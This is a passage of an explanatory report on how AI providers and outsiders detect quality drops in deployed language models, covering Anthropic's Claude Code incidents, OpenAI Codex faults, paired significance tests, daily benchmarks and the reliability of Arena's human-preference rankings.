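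Users' reports revealed the problem, but slowly. The first reports arrived in early August and looked like the usual variation in feedback, so Anthropic began to investigate only late in the month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with a routine server change made that day.

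### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next episode affected products built around the models, mainly Claude Code, and again had three overlapping causes. One was a lower default for reasoning effort, which Anthropic introduced deliberately on 4 March because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. The change also applied to Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile.

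Users disagreed, and Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". It now sets the default to "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for its other models. Anthropic knew roughly what users would lose but misjudged how much they would mind, so measuring accuracy better would not have prevented the mistake.

The caching bug began on 26 March with another attempt to save time. Claude Code keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has access to its reasons for each edit. Anthropic stores the processed conversation in a cache to avoid reprocessing it with every message, and deletes the cache after a period of inactivity. A user who returned after that had to wait for Claude to reprocess everything. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who gave the example of a 900,000-token conversation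 in which the first message after an hour's break could use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

To solve this, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a session resumed after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep deleting it at every later turn, leaving only the latest block. Claude could still see its earlier edits but not its reasons for them, and it became more forgetful and repetitive as the session continued. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reported using up their allowances unusually fast. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until 10 April.

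The bug had gone unnoticed in human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions in the terminal, the text window where many programmers use the tool. Finding the cause took more than a week.

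The final change lasted from 16 to 20 April and affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of them, the length limit lowered scores by 3% for both Opus models, and Anthropic withdrew it. A drop on one evaluation out of many may be chance, but that is less likely when two models show a similar drop.

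Users again supplied the decisive evidence. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use of the product. It credits people who sent reports from inside the program or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo, a user of Claude Code, analysed 6,852 of its session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had become more likely to edit before doing research, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The records are good evidence of drift but weaker evidence of its cause, since users may have changed their tasks too. However, the symptoms match the faults that Anthropic described.

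InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the length instructions remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The same user wrote a workaround and found that it improved Claude's output. InfoQ treats this as confirmation that the limit had done harm, but one person's impression of their own fix is too little evidence for that. A commenter raised a stronger objection, that Anthropic had published benchmark results with one system prompt and then changed the prompt without telling users. After the change, the published scores no longer described the product those users had.

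### Would the remedies of 2025 have caught the faults of 2026?

After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous quality tests on its live systems, and faster tools for investigating users' reports. It had already added the check for stray characters. These remedies fit the changes of 2026 unevenly:

| Remedy from 2025 | Lower default effort | Caching bug | Length limit |
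|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive tests for broken systems | No, nothing was broken | Only if they covered Claude Code | Only if they covered Claude Code |
| Continuous tests on live systems | Would have confirmed a known loss | Only with sessions left idle for an hour | Probably, if broad enough |
| Faster investigation of user reports | Could have shortened it | Could have shortened it | Could have shortened it |
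| Check for stray characters | No | No | No |

Most of the remedies were designed for faults in the systems that run the model. In 2026, those systems were working, and Anthropic could confirm this immediately, which suggests that it had become better at ruling out such faults. The new problems were in Claude Code, so tests run through the API could not detect them.

Continuous testing had the most potential, but only if Anthropic tested the product as customers used it. For the caching bug, this meant starting a task, leaving it for more than an hour and then continuing for several turns, and few test sets include a pause that long.

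Anthropic's new promises address the causes more directly. It will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, which might have caught the length limit before release. For any change that could make the model less capable, it will also use gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before it is extended further. Users could then object to a lower default before it reached everyone.

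More of Anthropic's staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. This may help less than it seems to with the caching bug, which Anthropic says it missed even when testing public versions. Automated code review looks more promising. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the related code, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic already knew which change to examine, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the same review would raise in ordinary work.

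### OpenAI's investigations of Codex

OpenAI has had similar trouble with Codex, its coding agent. After weeks of complaints around the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, it assigned a group of engineers to think of possible causes and test them one by one. OpenAI also required all employees to use the same setup as customers, which was stricter than what Anthropic promised six months later. Engineers improved the feedback command so that they could trace a complaint to the hardware that produced the answer.

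Tibo and the Codex team he leads report in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) that they found no single large fault. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found harmless differences. For example, OpenAI's software had begun adding two extra line breaks to each request. This had no effect on performance, so it counts as drift but not as regression or degradation.

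A change in how people worked may have mattered more. When a conversation nearly fills the space available to the model, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary, a process called compaction. Performance in tests fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used the feature. Suppose Codex succeeds in 80% of sessions without compaction and 60% of those with it. If the share with compaction rises from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate falls from 78% to 74%, even though no update has made Codex worse at either kind of session. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

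Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports that Tibo, OpenAI's Codex product lead, announced on 12 September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, that his team had worked with users to find and correct several faults. Some servers were misconfigured, which measurably lowered quality for the small share of traffic they handled. An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make Codex stop too early or reply to an old message. It affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, and OpenAI switched it off. These faults closely resemble Anthropic's misrouted requests and caching bug, which occurred in the same parts of its systems.

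The remaining fault came from customers' own instructions. Codex users can store "skills", sets of instructions that the agent loads when a task seems to need them. Some skills written for earlier models took effect too often with Astra or kept it from checking its work. The skills had not changed, but the new model was a regression, though only for users who relied on them. OpenAI's improvements reduced the problem on its side. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* also advises developers to revisit their skill descriptions and task prompts, which leaves customers with part of the work of a successful upgrade.

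## How a real drop is told apart from noise

In August 2025, Anthropic's tests were too noisy to show whether the first complaints about Claude reflected a real fault. Anyone who tests a system repeatedly has this problem, because scores vary even when the system stays the same.

### Why an unchanged model's score moves

Random sampling is the most obvious cause of noise. Developers can often turn it off by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero. The software then always takes the most likely token, but in practice the same question can still get different answers.

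The remaining differences come from rounding. A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs a huge number of additions for every token. Their order can depend on the hardware, the software and the batch, which is the group of requests a server processes together. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

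Most of these differences are too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, measured how often this changes a score. They gave Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, then ran the same command again. The score changed on 331 questions, 163 from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. All but three of these changes were in a set of hard mathematics problems. Those problems require the model to write out a solution, and a longer answer probably gives a small difference more chances to grow. Using different serving software, an older type of chip, or one chip instead of eight changed the score on 2.4% to 2.8% of questions.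 Reasoning models can vary more. The paper cites earlier work in which such differences moved a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%.

### Comparing question by question

Suppose a provider updates a model and tests both versions on the same 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 480 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 460 |

Accuracy has fallen from 52% to 50%. An evaluator who treats the two scores as independent would calculate a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 2.2 percentage points. The drop is smaller than that, so the evaluator would report no finding.

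This overestimates the noise. If the sample happens to contain a lot of hard questions, both versions score lower and the difference between them barely changes. Medical researchers have the same advantage when they measure the same patients before and after a treatment. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results like these in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues adapt it to ask only whether a model has become worse. It works as follows:

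1. Set aside the 940 questions on which the two versions got the same score.
2. Count the flips. There are 60, of which 40 went from right to wrong.
3. Assume that the versions are equally accurate. A flip is then as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin.
4. Calculate the chance of at least 40 heads in 60 tosses.

With b flips to wrong and c flips to right, this chance is

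p = [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Here p is about 0.007. If the update had done no harm, a result this lopsided would turn up about once in 150 comparisons. By the usual convention, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the drop is statistically significant. The p-value is not the probability that the model is unchanged, which also depends on how often updates do harm.

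The paired standard error is √60 / 1,000, or about 0.8 points, roughly a third of the other estimate. The test is one-sided because it counts only evidence of decline. Testing for drift in either direction would double the p-value to about 0.013. For answers with graded scores, such as marks out of ten, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. A computer randomly swaps the old and new scores within each question, thousands of times, and counts how often the swapped data show a drop as large as the real one.

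The number of flips matters as much as the size of the drop. If the same 2-point drop had come from 110 answers flipping from right to wrong and 90 flipping from wrong to right, p would be about 0.09. So no fixed drop in accuracy can serve as the alarm threshold for every model and benchmark.

The provider paid to run the 940 questions that did not flip, but they had no effect on p. It couldn't have known exactly which 60 would flip, but it can guess which questions are likely to. Kübler and colleagues ran the small Llama model ten times, with some random sampling, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. The model got the same score every time on 5,604 of them. Leaving these out almost halved the test but kept 86% of the flips caused by one real change to the model and 89% of those caused by another.

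The shorter test no longer measures the model's overall accuracy. It also favours borderline questions, which help detect slight damage to the whole model. But a fault that inserts stray Chinese characters could spoil answers to easy questions too, so a provider would be wise to keep some easy questions in the test.

### How small a drop the test can find

Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, applied the test to several ways of making a model cheaper to run. Most involved quantization, which stores numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. A selection of their results shows why the direction of flips matters more than their number:

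| Model and change | Flips | Drop in points | p, all benchmarks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command again | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, older chips | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and calculations | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 | under 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

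A negative drop in the table means a gain. The third and fourth rows have almost the same share of flips, but only the fourth shows a decline, with 1,241 flips to wrong and 1,042 to right. Earlier researchers had treated a drop of up to 2 points as negligible and a flip rate of 5% as a warning. The 2-point rule would have missed the decline in the fourth row, and the 5% rule would have flagged the third row, which shows no decline.

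The test also exposed a probable software fault. With 4-bit weights, the larger Llama model's accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. When Kübler and colleagues checked the same weights in different serving software, accuracy fell much less.

The smallest drop they report as significant, the 0.3 points in the last row, is less secure than the other findings. It comes from 453 flips to wrong and 395 to right. They combined results from several benchmarks in three ways: pooling all the flips, taking the benchmark with the strongest sign of decline, and combining the separate p-values. They counted a model as degraded if any of the three gave p below 0.05. For this model, the values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Using three tests makes a false alarm more likely, and a cutoff of 0.017, which allows for all three, would not have flagged the model. They also made 17 comparisons, so one result like this could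 easily be luck. There is much stronger evidence for the decline in a different 8-bit version of the same model, which lost 0.6 points with a pooled p of 0.00001.

Detecting small drops takes many questions. Kübler and colleagues' formula for the test's power implies that an 80% chance of detecting a drop d requires about 6.2 × f / d² questions, where f is the share of questions that flip. That is about 930 questions for a 2-point drop with 6% flips, and about 29,000 for a 0.3-point drop with 4.2% flips. The test shows only that a drop is real, and Kübler and colleagues note that a model with a small loss may still be worth using if it is faster or cheaper.

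### Testing every day

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for a single test. But a provider that tests an unchanged system every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and has an even chance of at least one within two weeks. Running separate tests for coding, mathematics and translation would multiply the number of false alarms.

One solution is to require stronger evidence at each check, but this makes the test less sensitive. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) calculates how much less sensitive for a monitor that averages the last 20 answers in a conversation with a model that is normally right 80% of the time. The smallest drop the monitor can reliably detect is 24 points if it checks once, and 38 points if it checks 67 times and divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among the checks. Pooling 18 conversations reduces these figures to 5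 and 9 points, so more data can make up for the extra checks.

A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses the data more efficiently by carrying evidence over from one day to the next. Suppose the provider runs both the old and the new version every day on the same 1,000 questions. It can keep a running score that starts at 1:

1. Multiply the score by 1.2 for each flip to wrong and by 0.8 for each flip to right.
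2. If the score is below 1 at the end of the day, reset it to 1.
3. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 365.

The usual version of the chart adds the logarithms of these factors, which explains its name. If the two versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to multiply the score by 1.2 as by 0.8. The average factor is therefore 1, and the score has no built-in tendency to grow. It follows mathematically that false alarms come at least 365 days apart on average, compared with 20 days for the daily test at the 5% level. With 60 flips a day, typical results would be:

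| Flips to wrong and to right | Drop in points | Score multiplied daily by | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 0 | 0.29 | None, as the score returns to 1 |
| 36 and 24 | 1.2 | 3.3 | Fifth day |
| 40 and 20 | 2.0 | 17 | Third day |

In the middle row, each day's results alone would give p of about 0.08, so a team that judged each day separately would usually miss the drop. The chart detects it within a week because it combines evidence across days. The tradeoff is that the chart takes three days to detect the 2-point drop, which a single paired test would typically find on the first day. A provider concerned about sudden, severe faults can add a separate alarm for very large daily drops.

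The provider must rerun the old version each day. If it compared every new run with one saved run, any luck in the saved run would skew every comparison. Suppose the old model happened to guess 20 hard questions correctly in that run. An unchanged model would miss some of them every day afterwards, which would look like a decline on the chart.

An outside tester usually can't run the old version of a chatbot and has to set the alarm using a period when nothing seems to have changed. This takes time because it requires many trial runs. As Şenol points out, 12 runs without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 22%. By the same calculation, showing that it is probably below 5% would take 59 such runs.

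### Daily scores on GardenBench

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) describe a public benchmark that outsiders can afford to run every day. It has about 105 questions on everyday tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph, decoding a word or listing the stops between two stations. A full run costs less than $50. They tested 16 models, most daily and some expensive ones less often. They conclude that performance varies "meaningfully" from day to day and that models may both improve and degrade after release.

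The results have no error bars or significance tests, but the likely size of the noise can be estimated. If 10% of answers flip between two runs of an unchanged model, chance alone typically moves the score by √(0.10 / 105), or about 3 points. If ten answers flipped, eight changing from right to wrong would not be significant (p = 0.055), but nine would be. That would be a net loss of eight questions, or nearly 8 points, in one day. Also, 30 of the questions could hardly reveal a change, because Claude Fable 5 got every bird and every country right and almost nothing right on the bookshelf photographs.

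None of the daily changes that Cummins-Mburu and colleagues describe is convincing by this standard. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which averaged 73% and 72%, swapped places in the ranking during August 2026. With a true gap of 1 point and noise of 3 points, the weaker model would score higher on about a third of days. They also found the widest swings in two DeepSeek models, which can't process images and so answered only the 35 or so text questions. With so few, the same flip rate produces noise of more than 5 points.

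Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report a "slight decrease" in GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 26 to 27 July, during a trial of the benchmark, but don't give the score for 27 July. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model since release, and they suggest that this may explain the fall. The fall could also be noise. The 26 July score, almost 75%, was the model's highest in the trial, and a record high is usually followed by a lower score. Cohere's Command A+ also dropped below two rivals on 27 July, which a change at OpenAI couldn't explain. If all 16 models had run on each of the trial's nine days, there would have been 128 day-to-day comparisons, and about six would pass a one-sided 5% test for a drop by chance.

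OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, describes changes meant to make the model cheaper to run without making it less intelligent. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the code that performs the model's calculations on the chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI also improved speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. If such changes work as intended, they produce flips in both directions and no overall drop. The post doesn't give dates for the changes, so it can't be used to show that any were made between 26 and 27 July. A fault in one of them could have lowered the score, but GardenBench provides no good evidence that this happened.

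Combining the daily runs would be more informative. If the noise is independent from day to day, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a lasting drop of 3 points would probably show up. The finding would apply only to those 105 questions. The drop might also reflect a change in the format of the model's answers, since GardenBench marks a correct answer wrong if the model adds any other text.

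### Checking which model is answering

Sometimes a customer only wants to check whether an interface still serves the same model. GardenBench includes a question about the model's name, but the answer is weak evidence because a model may be unable to name itself correctly and a system prompt can determine its answer.

A better method, known as model equality testing, compares samples of answers. Suppose a tester prompts a trusted copy of an open model 100 times to name a random fruit and gets "apple" 60 times. The interface under test returns "apple" 40 times out of 100. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester mixes the 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and repeats this thousands of times. The groups would differ by 20 or more apples in fewer than 1 in 100 splits, so the interface is probably serving something different. Real tests use many prompts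 and compare whole strings of text. Versions that cost less to run use prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, since even a slight change to the model can then alter the first token of the reply.

For a closed model, the tester has no trusted copy and must compare the model's current answers with ones saved earlier. This can show that the model has changed since then, but not whether the original was the one advertised. The method also detects any kind of drift, including improvements and harmless rounding differences, so a positive result is a reason to run a quality test. It can easily miss a fault that affects few requests, such as Anthropic's routing error when it first appeared.

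### Turning complaints into tests

The question set can improve with use. *GRAFITE* (Lee, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM system that turns users' complaints into permanent regression tests. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, a subject expert decides whether it reveals a real problem. If so, the expert adds it to an existing "issue", such as errors in geometry, or opens a new one. The expert then writes several tests for that issue, each with a prompt, scoring instructions and, where possible, a correct answer. In one test, the model must calculate the area of a triangle with a base of 6.5 metres and a height of 4.3 metres, and the correct answer is 13.975 square metres.

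GRAFITE can run these tests on every new version. A panel of language models marks each answer 0 or 1, and the answer passes if the average exceeds 0.5. A person can overrule the panel. Expert review takes time, which limits how many complaints can become tests.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated the system with 20 issues and 110 tests, drawn partly from an existing collection of chatbot conversations. They compared four Llama models and found a regression between Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, most clearly in reasoning, where the pass rate fell from 66.7% to zero. But there were only six reasoning tests. If the older model passed four and the newer one none, four results changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The result is worth investigating but doesn't meet the 5% standard.

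Tests that come from complaints are also biased, because they are chosen after the model has failed. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time, and a user complains after one of the failures. If the provider adds the question to its tests and reruns the same model, the model will pass 70% of the time, and the provider may believe that it has fixed something. The provider can avoid this mistake by running each new test several times on the current version before changing anything. A test that the current version always fails can reveal a regression only after the provider has fixed the problem.

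### When nobody knows the right answer

All these quality tests require someone to judge whether an answer is right. Live use often has no answer key, so developers may monitor proxies for accuracy, such as how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question several times. They hope these proxies will fall when accuracy does.

Şenol tested this hope in conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, a user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question whose answer depended on everything so far. A program calculated the correct answers. The study used three fairly old or small models, but only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for all the proxies:

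| Measure for GPT-4o-mini | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency (agreement between repeated answers) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence (no contradiction between successive steps) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability (similar wording in repeated answers) | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Accuracy fell almost to zero, while coherence fell slightly and stability rose. Consistency fell slowly, and mostly after accuracy had already collapsed. Harder questions don't explain the collapse, because accuracy also fell to about 0.1 in conversations that stayed easy throughout. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the full conversation, they answered more than 80% of the same easy questions correctly.

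A model that has miscounted the crates in a warehouse can reason consistently from the wrong number and give the same wrong answer every time. An alarm triggered only by a drop in coherence or stability would miss the error. An alarm triggered by any change might go off, but it wouldn't show whether the answers had got better or worse.

This decline happened within conversations, not after an update, and all the tasks involved tracking changing quantities. Proxies might work better for other faults, such as a bug that scrambles the output, which should make repeated answers disagree. Şenol also did not test measures based on the model's uncertainty about each token. Before relying on a proxy, a provider can test it on a deliberately worsened version of the system, using tasks with known answers.

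## Blind comparisons, and judges whose standards change

When a question has no answer key, a provider can ask people which of two answers they prefer. In a blind comparison, voters see the answers side by side without the names of the systems that wrote them, so a system's reputation can't sway the vote. The best-known public source of such votes is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as the research project Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. It is now a company, and in 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes collected.

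According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes before the site reveals their names. Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons, and on 12 May it began counting these votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that the prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder. It also reports that people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena estimates both biases and corrects the rankings for them.

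### How votes become a rating

A simple count of wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has a rating, and the chance that model A wins a decisive vote against model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Here Δ is A's rating minus B's. The 400-point scale comes from chess.

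| Gap in points | Stronger model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula can compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. This assumes that all the models' strengths fit on one scale. If A is better at code and C is better at poetry, the result of a vote between them depends on what people ask.

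A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Upsets have the most influence. If the ratings imply that a model should win 95% of the time, a loss pulls its rating down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

The predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so they would stay the same if every rating rose by 50 points. The site therefore has to fix the scale by giving one model an arbitrary rating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena gave Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, a rating of 1,114. A model can get a high rating without people finding its answers good, as long as they prefer them to its rivals' answers.

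Small gaps take many votes to establish. With n decisive votes, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near one half is 0.98/√n. A 5-point rating gap moves the win rate only 0.72 percentage points from a tie, and it takes roughly 18,500 decisive votes to shrink the margin to that size. Even then, the comparison would miss the gap about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 38,000 votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed, though most have more. At 1,000 decisive votes against equal opponents, the margin is about 22 rating points either way, so models a few places apart may be indistinguishable.

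### What wins a vote

Critics of Chatbot Arena soon complained that long, heavily formatted answers won too often. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran the site, responded with "style control", which adds each answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items to the rating formula. Suppose model A leads model B by 100 points but writes longer answers, and votes across all models suggest that this difference in length is worth 60 points by itself. A's lead shrinks to 40 points, which corresponds to winning 56% of votes. With style control on, Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third place on hard prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

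Style control can overcorrect, because some long answers win by providing more useful information. Arena has since argued that clear presentation is part of a good answer, so rewarding style is not in itself a mistake. It is more concerned about style that hides errors, which it acknowledges voters may miss because checking facts by hand is slow.

In July 2026, Arena therefore began to measure accuracy separately. AI search agents checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons, and judged 87% of the claims from ordinary text chats to be true. Models' accuracy ratings were only weakly related to their ratings from votes, and most of the voters' favourites did worse as accuracy received more weight. Arena now offers a ranking that gives accuracy 25% of the weight, but visitors have to switch it on.

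The accuracy score is also biased, in favour of cautious answers. It averages over an answer's claims, so an answer with one safe, true statement scores higher than an answer with nine true statements and one false one. Arena keeps the votes in the combined ranking partly to penalise unhelpful caution. Fact-checking doesn't address voters' other weaknesses, including a liking for flattery, which a later section examines.

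The voters also chose to visit a site for comparing AI models. Huang and colleagues point out that poetry and film recommendations were among the common topics on Chatbot Arena. A law firm has little reason to choose a model on that basis. Arena responded in November 2025 with separate rankings for expert-level prompts, about 5.5% of the total, and for eight occupational fields. These rankings help, but they group votes by prompt rather than by voter, so a vote on a medical question may come from a patient who can't tell which answer is right.

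### Private testing before release

In April 2025, researchers at several universities and at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, accused the site of favouring large companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million comparisons and found that providers could test several unnamed variants of a model at once and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it launched Llama 4.

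Reporting only the highest score from several variants can raise the result even if the variants are identical. Suppose a model's true rating is 1,200 and chance typically moves each measurement by 10 points. A single measurement will be 1,200 on average, but the highest of 27 will be about 1,220 on average. To show that this could happen in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice under different labels. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between.

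Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error. That is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that can keep the higher score benefits from this kind of luck. Arena's reply about the size of the benefit was stronger. The paper's simulations put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a similar figure of about 14 points for the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each.

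New votes remove luck, but not the effect of choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena considers it good that its site helps companies find their best model, but the model these voters like best may not be the best for anyone else. In a statement about Llama 4, quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that the public could download. Willison also criticised Arena's first response to the paper for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but one of the scores.

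The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Arena pointed to the policy that LMSYS published on 1 March 2024, which let providers test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in future that providers could test multiple variants, so the critics had a point. The current policy says this, and marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. Arena did not adopt the critics' main proposal, to publish the score of every variant, and still shares those results privately with the provider.

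A dispute about access to data was partly a misunderstanding. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, compared with 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models. Arena answered that open models received 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues had counted models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%. Adding the two groups gives 38.6% for open models, close to Arena's figure.

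The data is valuable to companies because they can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena reasonably objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by a language model, so the result doesn't measure how much human votes would shift. However, the extra data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks, which suggests that a company can train for Arena's kind of question without making its model better overall.

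Arena says it supports itself by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, so it also has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the top of a ranking. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes and recalculates all the ratings. On a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. The version that moved up had lost both of those votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

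These were the two votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, and deleting two at random would almost certainly not have changed it. The result shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. Close contests in other fields are fragile too, and in a similar ranking of NBA teams, deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

The ranking from a collection called MT-bench was much harder to change. Replacing its leader required removing 92 of the 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when the gaps between models are wide.

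Arena publishes margins of error with its ratings. A change of method in July 2025 widened them, so more models now share a rank. Huang and colleagues found that deleting a few votes could change even rankings based on such margins. They also cite research in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks. In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter for conversations where users try to make a model reveal its name, and in September it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

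### Unchanged models, harsher verdicts

All these criticisms concern which model people prefer. Chatbot Arena's voters could also say that both answers were bad, and that verdict depends on what each voter considers acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used it to test whether people's standards had changed. (This is a different team from the one that compared GPT-4's snapshots in 2023.)

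They took the site's public log and kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, either dated snapshots or open-weight models. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. They then measured how verdicts on the same pair changed over time. Comparing within pairs matters because the mix of models was changing. Suppose voters reject both answers 10% of the time for a strong pair and 30% for a weak one. If both figures rise by 4 points while the strong pair's share of the votes grows from 50% to 90%, the overall rejection rate falls from 20% to 16%, even though voters have become harsher on both pairs.

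For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both a 2023 period and a 2024 period, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved enough that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. This improvement roughly offset the judges' harsher standards, so the share across all votes rose only from 19.4% at the start of the period to 20.6% at the end.

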